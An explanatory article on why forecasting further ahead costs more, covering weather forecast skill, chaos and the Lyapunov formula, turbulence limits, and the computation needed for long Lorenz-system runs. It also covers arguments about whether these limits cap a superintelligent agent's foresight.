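# The rising cost of forecasting further ahead, and whether it limits what smarter agents can foresee

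## What does it mean to say that foresight gets costlier with distance?

Most subjects get harder to forecast the further ahead one looks. Weather is the best-documented example, since forecasters publish predictions every day and can check each one against what happened. The Met Office (2026), Britain's national weather service, checked its spring 2026 forecasts at about 120 sites. Its forecasts of maximum temperature came within 2°C of the measured value 95% of the time one day ahead and 77% of the time five days ahead. The accuracy of its wind direction forecasts fell more, from 89% to 63%. NOAA's *How Reliable Are Weather Forecasts?*, a page for schools from the US weather and ocean agency, gives rougher figures for longer forecasts. A seven-day forecast is right about 80% of the time, and one for ten days or more is right about half the time.

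Three weeks ahead, forecasters give odds for a two-week average instead of temperatures for particular towns and days. One of the *Week 3-4 Outlooks* (2026) from NOAA's Climate Prediction Center, issued on 2 October, gives the odds that the average temperature for 17 to 30 October will be above, near or below normal. For parts of the eastern United States it gives "equal chances", which means that the forecasters had almost nothing to add to the historical record. According to the Met Office's *‘Exact date’ weather forecast headlines and where they come from*, small differences in present conditions make it nearly impossible to be certain about the exact date of a heatwave weeks away, though news sites do publish such dates.

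Some writers generalize from cases like this one. They argue that predicting each further step into the future takes more resources than the last, and that in some systems the amount needed multiplies by a constant factor every time. An agent with vastly more knowledge and computing power than people have would then see only slightly further ahead than people do. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what the agent is trying to foresee and which resource is being measured.

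### Lead time, skill and the point where skill runs out

The lead time of a forecast is the time between when someone makes it and when the predicted event would happen. Forecasters measure skill at a given lead time, which is how much better a forecast does than a simple baseline, usually the long-run average for the place and season (called the climatology). Accuracy alone can make a forecaster look better than they are. For example, someone who predicts a dry July day in Cairo will nearly always be right, but they need only an almanac to do it.

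The Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation* (2003) defines 0 as the score expected by chance and 100 as a perfect record. *CPC Weeks 3-4 Temperature and Precipitation Outlooks* (Gottschalck, 2026) reports that from 2015 to 2025 the Center's outlooks for weeks three and four averaged +37 for temperature and +13 for precipitation, with no skill in some areas and seasons. These outlooks predicted only whether conditions would be above or below normal. If chance gets half of such predictions right, +37 means 68 or 69 correct predictions out of 100, and +13 means 56 or 57. The temperature score may slightly overstate forecasting skill, because in a warming climate "above normal" is the better guess even without a forecast.

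A fortnight's mean temperature is a coarse quantity, meaning an average or summary that ignores fine detail. Forecasters use coarse quantities at long lead times because daily fluctuations hide the remaining signal. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) describes a new AI model for this range at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which is scored on weekly averages for this reason. According to the paper, information about the atmosphere's starting state decays within roughly two to three weeks. The remaining skill comes from conditions that change more slowly, such as sea surface temperatures, soil moisture and the winds of the stratosphere. The October outlook, for instance, relied on a strong El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that lasts for months.

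The predictability limit is the lead time beyond which no forecast of a given quantity has useful skill. *Predictability* (Warner, 2012) offers a practical test: a model has reached the limit when its output resembles the real atmosphere no better than climatology does, or no better than the assumption that present conditions will persist. Each quantity has its own limit, so weather forecasting has no single one. Past failures can't establish a limit, because it depends on the best possible forecast, and someone may still make a better one. For example, ECMWF's AI Weather Quest is a live contest to forecast three and four weeks ahead. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) counted five models that beat climatology at both lead times between September and November 2025, and seven in the next three months. ECMWF (2026) reported that the number with positive scores had kept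 rising by the end of the contest's first year.

Weather forecasts have a limit largely because the atmosphere behaves like a chaotic system, in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially on average. An error that doubles every two days grows about a thousandfold in twenty. The growth can be uneven, however. In *Predictability and Chaos*, Smith (2003) gives the example of an error that stands still half the time and quadruples the other half. It grows as fast on average as an error that doubles at every step, but there are stretches when prediction is easy. In some chaotic systems, errors even shrink for a while. Smith warns more broadly that the average growth rate of tiny errors is not enough to determine when a forecast becomes useless, because that also depends on how large the errors are to begin with and what the user wants to know.

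### Measuring, computing and paying for the energy

People who call foresight expensive may mean any of three costs, and arguments on the subject often slide from one to another.

The first is the cost of measuring the present. NOAA's polar-orbiting satellites circle the Earth 14 times a day so that their instruments cover the whole planet twice daily, and they are only one of several observing systems. Whatever the instruments miss becomes initial-condition error, the difference between the true present state and the one the forecast starts from.

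*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) describes an experiment that comes close to isolating this cost. Vonich and Hakim left GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, unchanged and repeatedly adjusted its starting state until the forecast matched the weather that had followed. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set, with more precise arithmetic and a longer stretch of weather to match, skill for one mid-atmosphere pressure field remained statistically detectable for 33 days, though it fell below the usual threshold for practical use after 27.5. Each of these longer adjustments took about four hours on a single graphics chip, so computing power was hardly the obstacle. Forecasters lacked the right starting state, which Vonich and Hakim could find only because they already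 knew the outcome. However, the same starting states reduced the error by at most 21% in a second model, Pangu-Weather, which suggests that many of the adjustments had improved the forecast by compensating for GraphCast's own model error, meaning its wrong or simplified rules of change.

Second, forecasting further ahead takes more computation. A weather model computes the next state of the atmosphere from the last one, then repeats. ECMWF's AIFS-SUBS model moves in 24-hour steps, so a six-week forecast takes 42 steps and a twelve-week forecast takes 84. A single run is seldom enough. The Met Office runs its simulation hundreds of times from slightly different starting conditions, and its forecasters judge their confidence by how far the runs spread apart. The total computation is the number of steps times the work per step times the number of runs, and a longer forecast may increase more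 than one of these.

The third cost, energy, depends on the other two, but not in a fixed ratio. Schloer and colleagues report that a 46-day run of AIFS-SUBS on ECMWF's supercomputer uses about one two-hundredth of the energy of a run of the centre's physics-based model and finishes roughly 920 times faster. The two ratios differ because the models run on different kinds of chip. The comparison favours the AI model, which uses a coarser grid and 18 vertical levels rather than 137. The saving has little to do with forecasting distance. Across weeks two to six, the two models forecast about equally well overall. The AI model's clearest gain in range was eight more days of skill for the cloud-and-rain part of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a slow pulse of tropical weather.

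These costs need not grow at the same rate. Suppose that errors double every day. To forecast one day further at the same accuracy, the forecaster must halve the error in the initial measurements, but the computer only has to simulate one more day. The required precision therefore grows exponentially with the length of the forecast, while the computation grows linearly. A statement that the cost of foresight "grows exponentially" is incomplete unless it specifies which cost.

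### What no spending removes

Better instruments and faster computers reduce ignorance of things that somebody could know, but not true randomness. Quantum particles that nobody is measuring have no precise position to discover, as Quanta Magazine (2025) explains in an article on the limits of an imaginary perfect predictor. A physicist who knows the half-life of a radioactive substance to many digits still cannot predict when a particular atom will decay. This randomness would matter little to most forecasts if it stayed at the quantum scale, but a chaotic system can amplify it until it changes events that people care about.

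Missing information is the other obstacle. Some facts left no recoverable trace. Others lie outside the system the forecaster is watching, or do not exist yet, such as a decision a government has yet to make. Smith reports a stronger result for chaotic systems. Even with a perfect model and imperfect observations reaching back into the infinite past, a forecaster cannot pin down the current state, because a set of states will always fit everything observed. The best forecast then weights each of those states properly and gives a set of probabilities. In this sense, the entry on *predictability* in the American Meteorological Society's Glossary of Meteorology allows that limits may remain even with arbitrarily accurate models and observations.

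Physicists have recently found another obstacle to prediction, undecidability, in collections of quantum particles and in some models of fluid flow. A question about a system's eventual fate is undecidable if no general procedure can answer it, even with an exact description of the starting state and unlimited computing time.

### How a cost can grow with lead time

Suppose a one-day forecast takes one unit of resources. The table compares four ways this amount might grow with lead time. Under the logarithmic law, each doubling of the lead time adds one unit. Under the linear law, each extra day adds one unit. In the polynomial example, the number of units is the cube of the number of days, and in the exponential example, it doubles with every extra day.

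| Lead time | Logarithmic | Linear | Polynomial (cube) | Exponential (doubles daily) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 days | 3.3 | 5 | 125 | 16 |
| 10 days | 4.3 | 10 | 1,000 | 512 |
| 20 days | 5.3 | 20 | 8,000 | 524,288 |
| 30 days | 5.9 | 30 | 27,000 | about 537 million |

Up to day 11, forecasting takes fewer resources under the exponential law than under the cubic one, so we may not be able to tell from a short record of resource use which law applies. By day 30, it takes about 20,000 times as many resources under the exponential law.

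We can also reverse the table and ask how much further ahead a bigger budget reaches. Suppose a forecaster who can afford to forecast one day ahead receives a thousand times the money. The forecaster can now reach a thousand days under the linear law and ten under the cubic law. Under the exponential law, where the cost doubles every day, the larger budget adds only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply the cost by 1,024. A millionfold budget adds about twenty days, and a billionfold budget about thirty. In general, if the cost doubles every *d* days, multiplying the budget by *B* adds *d* × log₂ *B* days.

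The formula implies that a given proportional increase in resources adds the same amount of time to any forecast. Ten more days make a large difference to a one-day forecast but little to a hundred-day one. The doubling interval *d* also matters as much as the shape of the curve. If the required resources doubled with every year of distance instead of every day, the same thousandfold increase would add ten years, so exponential growth does not by itself restrict an agent to short forecasts.

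### A strong claim and a weaker one

The strong claim appears in *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (Guinn, 2020), a paper for the 2020 conference of the Florida Artificial Intelligence Research Society (FLAIRS). In it, the computer scientist Curry Guinn responds to the hypothesis of a technological singularity, in which machines smarter than people design still smarter machines, and so on without an obvious end. Guinn accepts for the sake of argument that computing power will keep growing exponentially, and defines greater intelligence as being better at predicting the future, anticipating how one's own actions would change it, and choosing the actions that serve one's goals. Guinn argues that exponential gains in knowledge may bring only "modest linear increases in the ability to predict the future or make plans", so superintelligent machines might be barely more capable than people,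 if at all.

Guinn gives two reasons for this, which correspond to two of the costs above. The first is chaos, where the scarce input is precise measurement. Guinn illustrates this with calculations on simple equations. The second is branching, where possible futures multiply with each step of a plan and the scarce input is computation. The evidence for this is an experiment with a chess program. "Knowledge" in the paper's summary has to cover both precise measurement and computation.

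Heninger and Johnson (2023) defend the weaker claim in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term prospects of AI. They consider an agent with unlimited cognitive ability that must still obey the laws of physics. Such an agent might have little room to outdo people at a task, either because people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that nobody can ever do it well. They argue that chaos theory proves that tasks of the second kind exist, and so there are "ceilings on some particular abilities". Their likely examples include some aspects of human behaviour, though they call the question of chaos in the whole brain partly unsolved.

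The two papers agree on the arithmetic. Heninger and Johnson's remark that reducing the initial uncertainty brings "only" logarithmic returns is equivalent to Guinn's point that exponentially more input yields linear gains in reach. The papers disagree about how much of the world this relationship governs. Heninger and Johnson say that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room above human performance, and that the statistics of simple chaotic systems stay predictable after the details no longer are. Their claim requires only that some tasks have a provable ceiling. Guinn's requires that chaos or branching dominate most of what an agent would want to foresee, and that the reach of an agent's foresight be a fair measure of its abilities. A machine that could not predict next month's rainy days but designed medicines far better than any chemist would be consistent with Heninger and Johnson's weaker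 claim but contradict Guinn's.

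## How much better must the present be measured to predict one step further?

Guinn's argument from chaos rests on a formula that takes only a few lines to derive. Write δ for the initial-condition error and λ for the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which small errors grow. After a time *t*, the error is about δe^(λt). If the forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast stays useful until the time *T* at which δe^(λT) = Δ. Taking logarithms gives the range of the forecast:

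*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Each extra day requires dividing the initial error by e^λ once more, so the required precision grows exponentially with the length of the forecast, but the number of digits needed grows only linearly. Each extra bit (binary digit) of a measurement halves its error, so another day takes λ/ln 2 more bits, however long the forecast already is. If errors double daily, a thirty-day forecast needs thirty bits, which fit into four bytes of computer memory, but the instrument's error must be about a billion times smaller than the error the forecaster will accept.

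Accepting ten times as much error in the prediction extends the forecast by the same amount of time as measuring the present ten times more accurately, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the two errors.

*Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the formula holds only when both δ and Δ are tiny compared with the system's normal variation, because an error cannot keep growing exponentially once it is as large as the difference between two randomly chosen states. This condition matters a great deal in a turbulent fluid but hardly at all in a system with one characteristic size and speed.

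### Counting the bits in simple systems

The logistic map, a well-studied example, repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Its Lyapunov exponent is exactly ln 2, so a forecast loses one bit of precision per step, and each extra decimal digit in the starting value extends the forecast by about 3.3 steps. The map also has an exact solution, which lets a forecaster calculate step *n* directly, without computing the steps before it. Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, proved that this shortcut gives essentially no extra range. The solution takes an angle determined by the starting value and multiplies it, along with any error in it, by 2^*n*, so the forecaster still needs to know the starting value about as precisely as before.

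In *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, Guinn uses a similar rule: square the number and subtract 1.9. The number is a position in metres, starting at 0.5 and updated once per second. If the forecaster's starting position is off by one angstrom (10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom), the prediction is more than 50% wrong after 49 steps. With a measurement a million times more precise, this happens after 74 steps. A factor of a million is about 20 bits, so each of the 25 extra steps requires about 0.8 bits of added precision on average, and the error must grow by a factor of about 1.74 per step.

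Guinn then refines the measurement to the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres, below which many physicists expect distance to lose its meaning. The forecast reaches 3.14 times as far as it did with one-angstrom precision. The formula gives nearly the same ratio, since 25 more decimal digits, at about four steps each, add roughly 104 steps to the original 49.

The gain looks small as a ratio of 3.14 partly because measuring to an angstrom is already very precise. Someone who could measure only to a millimetre would see about 20 steps ahead, and measuring to the Planck length would let them see nearly eight times as far. Each extra digit of precision adds the same number of steps from either starting point, so the gain per digit is a fairer measure than the ratio. In Guinn's other calculation, for three bodies moving under one another's gravity, the forecast reached 1,865 seconds with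 measurements to one angstrom and 10,394 seconds with measurements to 10^-35 metres. That is 5.6 times as far, or about 340 seconds for each extra digit.

Jeffrey Heninger's pinball calculation for AI Impacts shows the physical origin of such a growth rate. Three round disks of radius *R* = 2 cm stand in a triangle, at least *L* = 5 cm apart, and a ball bounces among them without friction. If two balls travel on parallel paths a tiny distance *b* apart, they hit a disk at slightly different points on its curved edge, where the directions the surface faces differ by at least *b*/*R*. Reflection doubles that difference, so the paths then diverge by an angle of at least 2*b*/*R*. When the balls reach the next disk, they are at least 2*L*/*R* = 5 times as far apart as before.

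Twelve bounces multiply the distance by 5^12, or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the middle of a disk while the other misses it completely. Each bounce uses up 2.3 bits of precision. This calculation understates the difficulty, because it assumes the forecaster knows the ball's initial velocity perfectly and counts only the smallest possible growth at each bounce.

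### Three bodies and the Planck length

Outside textbook examples, the growth rate and the time over which it acts both vary with the starting state. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020) measured how widely they vary in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, by simulating 1,212 systems of three equal masses that start at rest, fall towards each other and swing around until one escapes. They checked whether a simulation had followed the true path by running it forwards to the escape, then backwards to see whether the bodies returned to where they began.

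About half the systems failed this test at roughly the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. Adding digits reduced the failures slowly. The fraction that failed fell in proportion to the numerical error raised to the power 0.029, so halving the number of failures takes about ten more decimal digits. Some systems are therefore easy to predict from quite crude data, while others remain unpredictable after almost any improvement in precision.

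Boekholt and colleagues applied this to three black holes, each with a million times the mass of the sun, that start about a parsec (3.3 light years) apart with no overall rotation. A parsec is about 10^51 Planck lengths. They estimated that for up to 5% of such triples, a forecaster would need to know the starting positions to better than one Planck length. They call these triples "fundamentally unpredictable", which is true only if no finer difference could be measured. The estimate is also only for triples with almost no rotation, and a different mix of starting states would probably give a different figure. Even so, in these cases gravity alone, without friction or collisions, makes prediction require more precision than physics may allow.

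Some starting states also lead to regular motion rather than chaos. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) describes simulations of three-body systems whose neighbouring starting positions differed by about 1/320 of a Planck length. Even at that spacing, regular patches appeared among the chaotic ones. Inside a regular patch, a microscopic shift in starting position does not change the outcome.

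The statistics of the triples were also much easier to get right than the outcomes of individual triples. Boekholt and colleagues compared how long the triples lasted in their crudest simulations, with a tolerance of 10^-6, and in their most accurate, with a tolerance of 10^-70. Many individual lifetimes changed, but a standard statistical test detected no difference between the two distributions of lifetimes.

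Errors can also grow slowly in a chaotic system. Boekholt and colleagues give the solar system's Lyapunov time, which is 1/λ, as about 5 million years. By the formula, each extra decimal digit of precision in the planets' positions adds about 11.5 million years to the forecast. The forecast still lengthens only logarithmically with precision, but that would not matter to anyone planning for the next ten thousand years.

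### Systems where errors grow slowly

*Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II* (2023) calls a system's response to a small disturbance regular if the disturbance grows more slowly than exponentially. For example, a clock that gains one second a day is ten seconds fast after ten days and a hundred seconds fast after a hundred. To keep the clock within the same tolerance for twice as long, the clockmaker has to halve the error in its rate, which takes one more bit of precision. The number of bits needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the lead time.

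*Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast in training neural networks to forecast. It proves that the sensitivity of the training error to the network's settings grows exponentially with lead time in a chaotic system, and linearly in one that repeats a cycle. In the paper's experiments, sensitivity grew exponentially for a double pendulum and a simple weather-like model, and linearly for a repeating cycle, as the proof predicts. But it also grew linearly for a food-web model that is formally chaotic, so a forecaster who knows that a system is chaotic may still not know which law will apply over the lead times of interest.

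### One system with two laws

*Prediction Accuracy Can Select the Scaling Law of Required Precision* (Kim, 2026) shows that the same system can be hard or easy to predict, depending on how accurate the forecast has to be. Systems therefore can't always be sorted into chaotic ones that are hard to predict and regular ones that are easy.

Kim counts the bits a forecaster must add to what they already know about each input to keep the worst possible error within the tolerance for the whole forecast. A stricter tolerance usually adds the same number of bits at every lead time, as in the Lyapunov formula. It can change how the number of bits depends on lead time only if it makes a new input matter or if the errors stop following one common pattern of growth.

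The exact example has three numbers, *u*, *v* and *z*, each marking a position on a circle of circumference 1. At every step, *u* moves forward by *v*, *v* stays the same, and *z* is multiplied by a whole number *m* (2 or more) and then moves forward by *u*. The forecaster has to predict *u* and *z*. Kim scales the error in *z* so that knowing nothing about *z* counts as an error of *a*, which is less than a half.

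If the tolerance is *a* or more, the forecaster can ignore *z*. As with the clock, the error in *u* after *N* steps is its initial error plus *N* times the error in *v*. So the error in *v* must shrink in proportion to 1/*N*, and the forecaster needs a total of log₂ *N* bits plus a constant.

Below *a*, the forecaster must track *z*, whose error grows by a factor of *m* at each step. Errors in *u* and *v* also matter much more, because *v* feeds into *u* and *u* feeds into *z*, where they grow just as fast. The errors in all three inputs must shrink like 1/*m*^*N*, which takes 3*N* log₂ *m* bits plus a constant. If *m* is 2, extending the forecast from 1,000 steps to 2,000 takes one more bit at the coarse tolerance and 3,000 more at the fine one.

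The Lyapunov formula still applies. The coarse forecast needs less precise measurements because it leaves out the chaotic variable entirely, so it only helps someone who doesn't need to predict that variable.

Kim also tested the idea on Lorenz-84, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's 1984 three-equation model of the atmosphere. One variable represents the westerly winds and the other two represent large eddies. Kim drove the model with a regular external cycle and defined a target that combines the eddies with a moving pattern of amplitude 3 following the cycle. In a long run, the strength of the eddies never exceeded 2.43. A forecaster with a tolerance of 2.70 can therefore ignore them and track only the cycle, which takes about log₂ *T* + 4.6 bits.

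With a tolerance of 0.35, the eddies matter, and the number of bits needed rises almost in a straight line as the forecast gets longer. Across 64 starting states, the median rose by 1.01 bits per unit of model time. When Kim fitted each start separately, the middle half of the results ran from 0.70 to 1.47, so the extra bits needed for a longer forecast depended a good deal on the state of the model's weather. The 1.01 figure is about what the Lyapunov formula would suggest. With similar settings, the model's exponent is between 0.14 and 0.18, which means 0.20 to 0.26 bits per time unit for each input. The five inputs (the three variables and the cycle's position and speed) give a total of 1.0 to 1.3.

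The test has some weaknesses. The fine-tolerance figure comes from equations that hold only for very small errors. Kim checked it with pairs of full simulations, which also showed roughly linear growth, but only up to about 40 time units, where the set of test errors became too coarse. The limit on the eddies is the largest value in one run rather than a proven maximum. More importantly, Kim built the easy part into the target. The calculation shows that the switch can happen in a model with continuous motion, but not how often the things people want to predict contain a regular part large enough to be useful.

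### When better measurement stops helping

In the systems discussed so far, as in Lorenz's 1963 model of chaos, a forecaster who measured the present with enough bits could reach any lead time. Lorenz argued in a 1969 paper that this is impossible for some fluids, where the range of a forecast "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, regards this limit, rather than the better-known chaos of the 1963 model, as the true butterfly effect.

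The argument depends on small motions being faster than large ones. According to Palmer, errors in the position and strength of a cyclone double about every three days, errors in the clouds inside it double sooner, and errors in the turbulence below the scale of the clouds double sooner still. Suppose a weather model with perfect observations can predict cyclones seven days ahead. If each halving of its grid spacing adds smaller motions whose errors grow twice as fast, the first halving extends the forecast by three and a half days and the second by a day and three quarters. The total approaches 14 days but never passes it, however fine the grid becomes.

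Palmer chose the factor of one half for illustration. Palmer, in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*, derives a more realistic one from the theory of turbulence. The energy of a turbulent flow at wavenumber *k* (the inverse of an eddy's size) is proportional to *k*^(−5/3), which makes the speed of the eddies proportional to *k*^(−1/3). An eddy's turnover time is its size divided by its speed, so it is proportional to *k*^(−2/3). Assume that an error takes about one turnover time to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large. Each halving of size then multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. The time for an error to climb from infinitely small eddies to the largest ones is

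1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … = 1/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7

times the turnover time of the largest eddies.

How quickly the sum settles depends on the slope of the energy spectrum, which is how steeply energy falls off towards small scales. *Atmospheric predictability* (Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues, 2019) gives the factors for three slopes: 2^(−2/3) for −5/3, 2^(−1/3) for −7/3, and 1 for −3. The table shows the resulting forecast range, in turnover times of the largest eddies, for a forecaster who can observe a given number of eddy sizes, each half the previous one.

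| Eddy sizes observed | Slope −5/3 | Slope −7/3 | Slope −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 10 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 20 |
| No limit | 2.7 | 4.8 | No limit |

In the last column, every halving adds the same amount of time, as in the Lyapunov formula. In the first column, a forecaster who observes ten sizes has already achieved about 99% of the possible gain.

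Valadão and colleagues reach the same result by letting the growth rate depend on the size of the error, δ. In turbulence, errors large enough to matter in practice grow at a rate proportional to 1/δ², so smaller errors grow faster. The range of the forecast is proportional to Δ² − δ², with no logarithm, where δ is now the initial error and Δ is the tolerated one. If the initial error is a tenth of the tolerated one, the forecast reaches 99% of its maximum range. Making the initial measurement ten times more precise raises this to 99.99%.

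Durran and Weyn (2016) note that the real atmosphere's spectrum has the −5/3 slope only at wavelengths below about 400 km. At larger scales the slope is −3 and errors spread more slowly, so the figure of 2.7 does not describe the whole atmosphere. Even the −3 column may be too optimistic. When Leung and colleagues simulated a two-dimensional flow with roughly this slope, the time per halving still shrank, which would make the total finite. Their mathematical argument also pointed to a finite range in practice for this slope, and they could not explain why Lorenz's reasoning gave a different answer.

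Lorenz's two-dimensional model also appeared to contradict a mathematical proof. Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved that, for two-dimensional flow, solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, depend continuously on the starting state. For any lead time, a small enough initial error must therefore give a good forecast.

In *The real butterfly effect*, Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) help to resolve this by arguing that the limit holds for errors that are small compared with weather systems but large compared with the tiniest eddies, which viscosity smooths away. Leung and colleagues worked out the mathematics for two dimensions. The proof guarantees only that the final error is at most some multiple of the initial one. If the spectrum's slope is shallower than −3, that multiple grows exponentially as a model resolves smaller eddies, until the model reaches the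 scale where viscosity takes over. Weather models are at least seven or eight orders of magnitude short of that scale. Such a flow is predictable indefinitely in principle, but no forecaster could get near the precision required.

For three-dimensional flow, Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the limit followed rigorously from the equations. *Onsager's "Ideal Turbulence" Theory* (2024) disputes the explanation in the 2014 paper, which linked the limit to the possibility that the Navier–Stokes equations have more than one solution for the same starting state. Simulations show the same kind of unpredictability in a two-dimensional flow, where the solution is known to be unique. The dispute is over what causes the effect, not whether it exists. Palmer, Döring and Seregin themselves describe the effect in the atmosphere as intermittent, and think forecasters can anticipate it by comparing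 many runs, as the Met Office does.

Vonich and Hakim found traces of skill 33 days ahead by adjusting GraphCast's starting state, but GraphCast may understate how fast small-scale errors grow. Palmer describes a test in which Tobias Selz and George Craig divided the initial error by 1,000. The small-scale errors then grew rapidly in physics-based models, as Lorenz's argument predicts, but not in Pangu-Weather, an AI model. Real observations always contain large small-scale errors, so Pangu-Weather could not learn from them what happens when those errors are tiny. If GraphCast has the same flaw, its long range may partly reflect a simulated atmosphere that is easier to predict than the real one.

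### The floor under any measurement

Below the smallest eddies, viscosity makes the flow smooth and the Lyapunov formula applies again, but the exponent is so large that extra precision adds very little forecast time. Valadão and colleagues consider a wind of 10 metres per second and a distance of a kilometre, for which the Reynolds number (a measure of how weak viscosity is compared with the flow) is about a billion. In their formula, the exponent λ is the square root of this number, or about 32,000 per turnover time of the largest eddies. Predicting one more turnover time, less than two minutes in this case, would require measuring the present to more than 13,000 further decimal digits.

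Heat makes those digits meaningless, because air molecules are in constant random motion. Valadão and colleagues simulated a simplified model of turbulence twice from the same starting state, changing only the random thermal jitter, and the two runs still separated. The team calculated that the difference reaches the largest scales in about one turnover time of the largest eddies. Even a perfect measurement of the present would not prevent this, because the jitter continues after the measurement.

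It is more doubtful that an actual butterfly could cause a tornado. In Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, Pielke, Shen and Zeng reply to Palmer that it could not, because friction between molecules damps such a small disturbance. Valadão and colleagues found that such a disturbance does shrink at first, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. It can grow again later, but by then it may be too small to distinguish from thermal noise. The answer matters little to forecasters, because thermal noise would limit their forecasts even if butterflies had no effect.

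Quantum mechanics also limits how precisely the present can be measured. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle says that the more exactly an object's position is fixed, the less exactly its velocity can be. Heninger uses this to argue that nobody could measure a pinball's position more precisely than the width of an atom, and therefore that nobody could predict more than 12 bounces. But the principle allows much more precision than that for something as heavy as a pinball. If the ball weighs 80 grams and moves at a metre per second, the best compromise between position and velocity leaves an initial error of around 10^-17 metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. By the formula, those seven extra digits of precision add about ten bounces, which raises the quantum limit from 12 to about 22. Thermal motion in the ball and the disks would probably make the forecast fail well before the 22nd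 bounce.

Predictions of much larger objects face an equally strict limit, though it may be further off. *On the inherent self-excited macroscopic randomness of chaotic three-body system* (2014) considers three bodies in a space the width of the Milky Way, with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.1681. A Planck length is about 10^-56 of that width. By the formula, an uncertainty of one Planck length would grow to the size of the galaxy in about 760 of the model's time units.

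Even a perfect quantum calculation could not predict where the pinball will be after enough bounces, only the odds of each position. In the earlier of the two articles above, Palmer quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who points out that a small change in a quantum system's initial state tends to cause only a small change in the predicted final state. This is a reason to doubt that quantum mechanics has chaos of this kind, but the predicted state may itself cover many outcomes. Heninger describes the pinball as a wave packet, a narrow spread of possible positions, and argues that its width grows at the same exponential rate as the error in the ordinary calculation. A packet that starts as wide as an atom is several centimetres wide after 12 bounces, and a bounce or two later the ball could be almost anywhere on the table.

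## How does the amount of computation grow with the length of the forecast?

A forecaster who knew the present state and the rules of change exactly would still have to work out what follows, and a longer forecast would take more computation. For a chaotic system with only a few variables, the computation grows as a power of the lead time *T*, which is far slower than exponential growth.

A computer stores each number to a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. Chaos magnifies rounding errors just as it magnifies measurement errors, so the computer needs extra digits even if it starts from the exact present state. By the Lyapunov formula, the number of digits needed grows in proportion to *T*. The number of time steps also grows in proportion to *T*. The work for each arithmetic operation grows only as a power of the number of digits, so the total computation grows only as a power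 of *T*.

### The Lorenz system to time 10,000

Lorenz's 1963 model has three variables, which change according to

d*x*/d*t* = 10(*y* − *x*), d*y*/d*t* = 28*x* − *y* − *xz*, d*z*/d*t* = *xy* − (8/3)*z*.

The Lorenz system's Lyapunov exponent is about 0.906 per unit of model time, so an error grows tenfold every two and a half units. Over 10,000 units it grows by a factor of e^9,060, or about 10^3,935. A computer would therefore have to carry at least about 3,900 digits for any of them to be correct at the end.

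Liao and Wang (2013) computed this far ahead in *On the mathematically reliable long-term simulation of chaotic solutions of Lorenz equation*. They carried 4,180 digits and used 1,200 processors of the Tianhe-1A supercomputer for 221 hours, just over nine days. A second run with 4,515 digits confirmed the answer. The three numbers that describe the model's state fit into about five kilobytes. The model started at (−15.8, −17.48, 35.64) and ended very near there, at (−15.8173, −17.3669, 35.5584).

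The method was a Taylor series, which extrapolates a variable over a short step from its rates of change at one moment (its speed, acceleration and so on). Liao and Wang used 3,500 terms at each step. Hristov, Hristova and colleagues (2021), in *On the efficient parallel computing of long term reliable trajectories*, later reached time 11,000 with fewer processors, partly by varying the step length. The table compares these runs with two shorter ones.

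| Time reached | Digits carried | Terms in the series | Processors | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (2009) | 800 | 400 | No parallel computing | About a month |
| 1,000 (2013) | 1,000 | 400 | 8 | Under 1.5 hours |
| 10,000 (2013) | 4,180 | 3,500 | 1,200 | 9 days 5 hours |
| 11,000 (2021) | 4,566 | 5,240 | 256 | 9 days 18 hours |

Each term depends on all the earlier ones, so computing *N* terms takes about *N*² multiplications. The numbers of terms, steps and digits needed all grow in proportion to *T*. If multiplying two numbers took time proportional to their length, the total work would be proportional to *T* × *T*² × *T* = *T*⁴. The best multiplication methods come close to that. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's models found a method slightly faster than the *n* log *n* operations that had been the barrier for *n*-digit numbers, but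 the gain is too small to matter here.

The running times fit this reasoning fairly well. Hristov and colleagues checked their result with a second run that had about 5% more digits and 5% more terms over the same interval. The rule predicts 15% more time, and the run took 16% more. Liao and Wang's long run had ten times the lead time of their short one, for which a fourth-power law predicts 10,000 times as many processor-hours. It used about 265,000, at least 22,000 times as many as the short run. Part of the excess may come from the difficulty of keeping 1,200 processors busy at once. Under an exponential law in which every extra 1,000 units multiplied the processor-hours by ten, the long run would have needed a billion times as many as the short one.

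Under a fourth-power law, a thousand times the computing power extends the forecast to 5.6 times its previous length.

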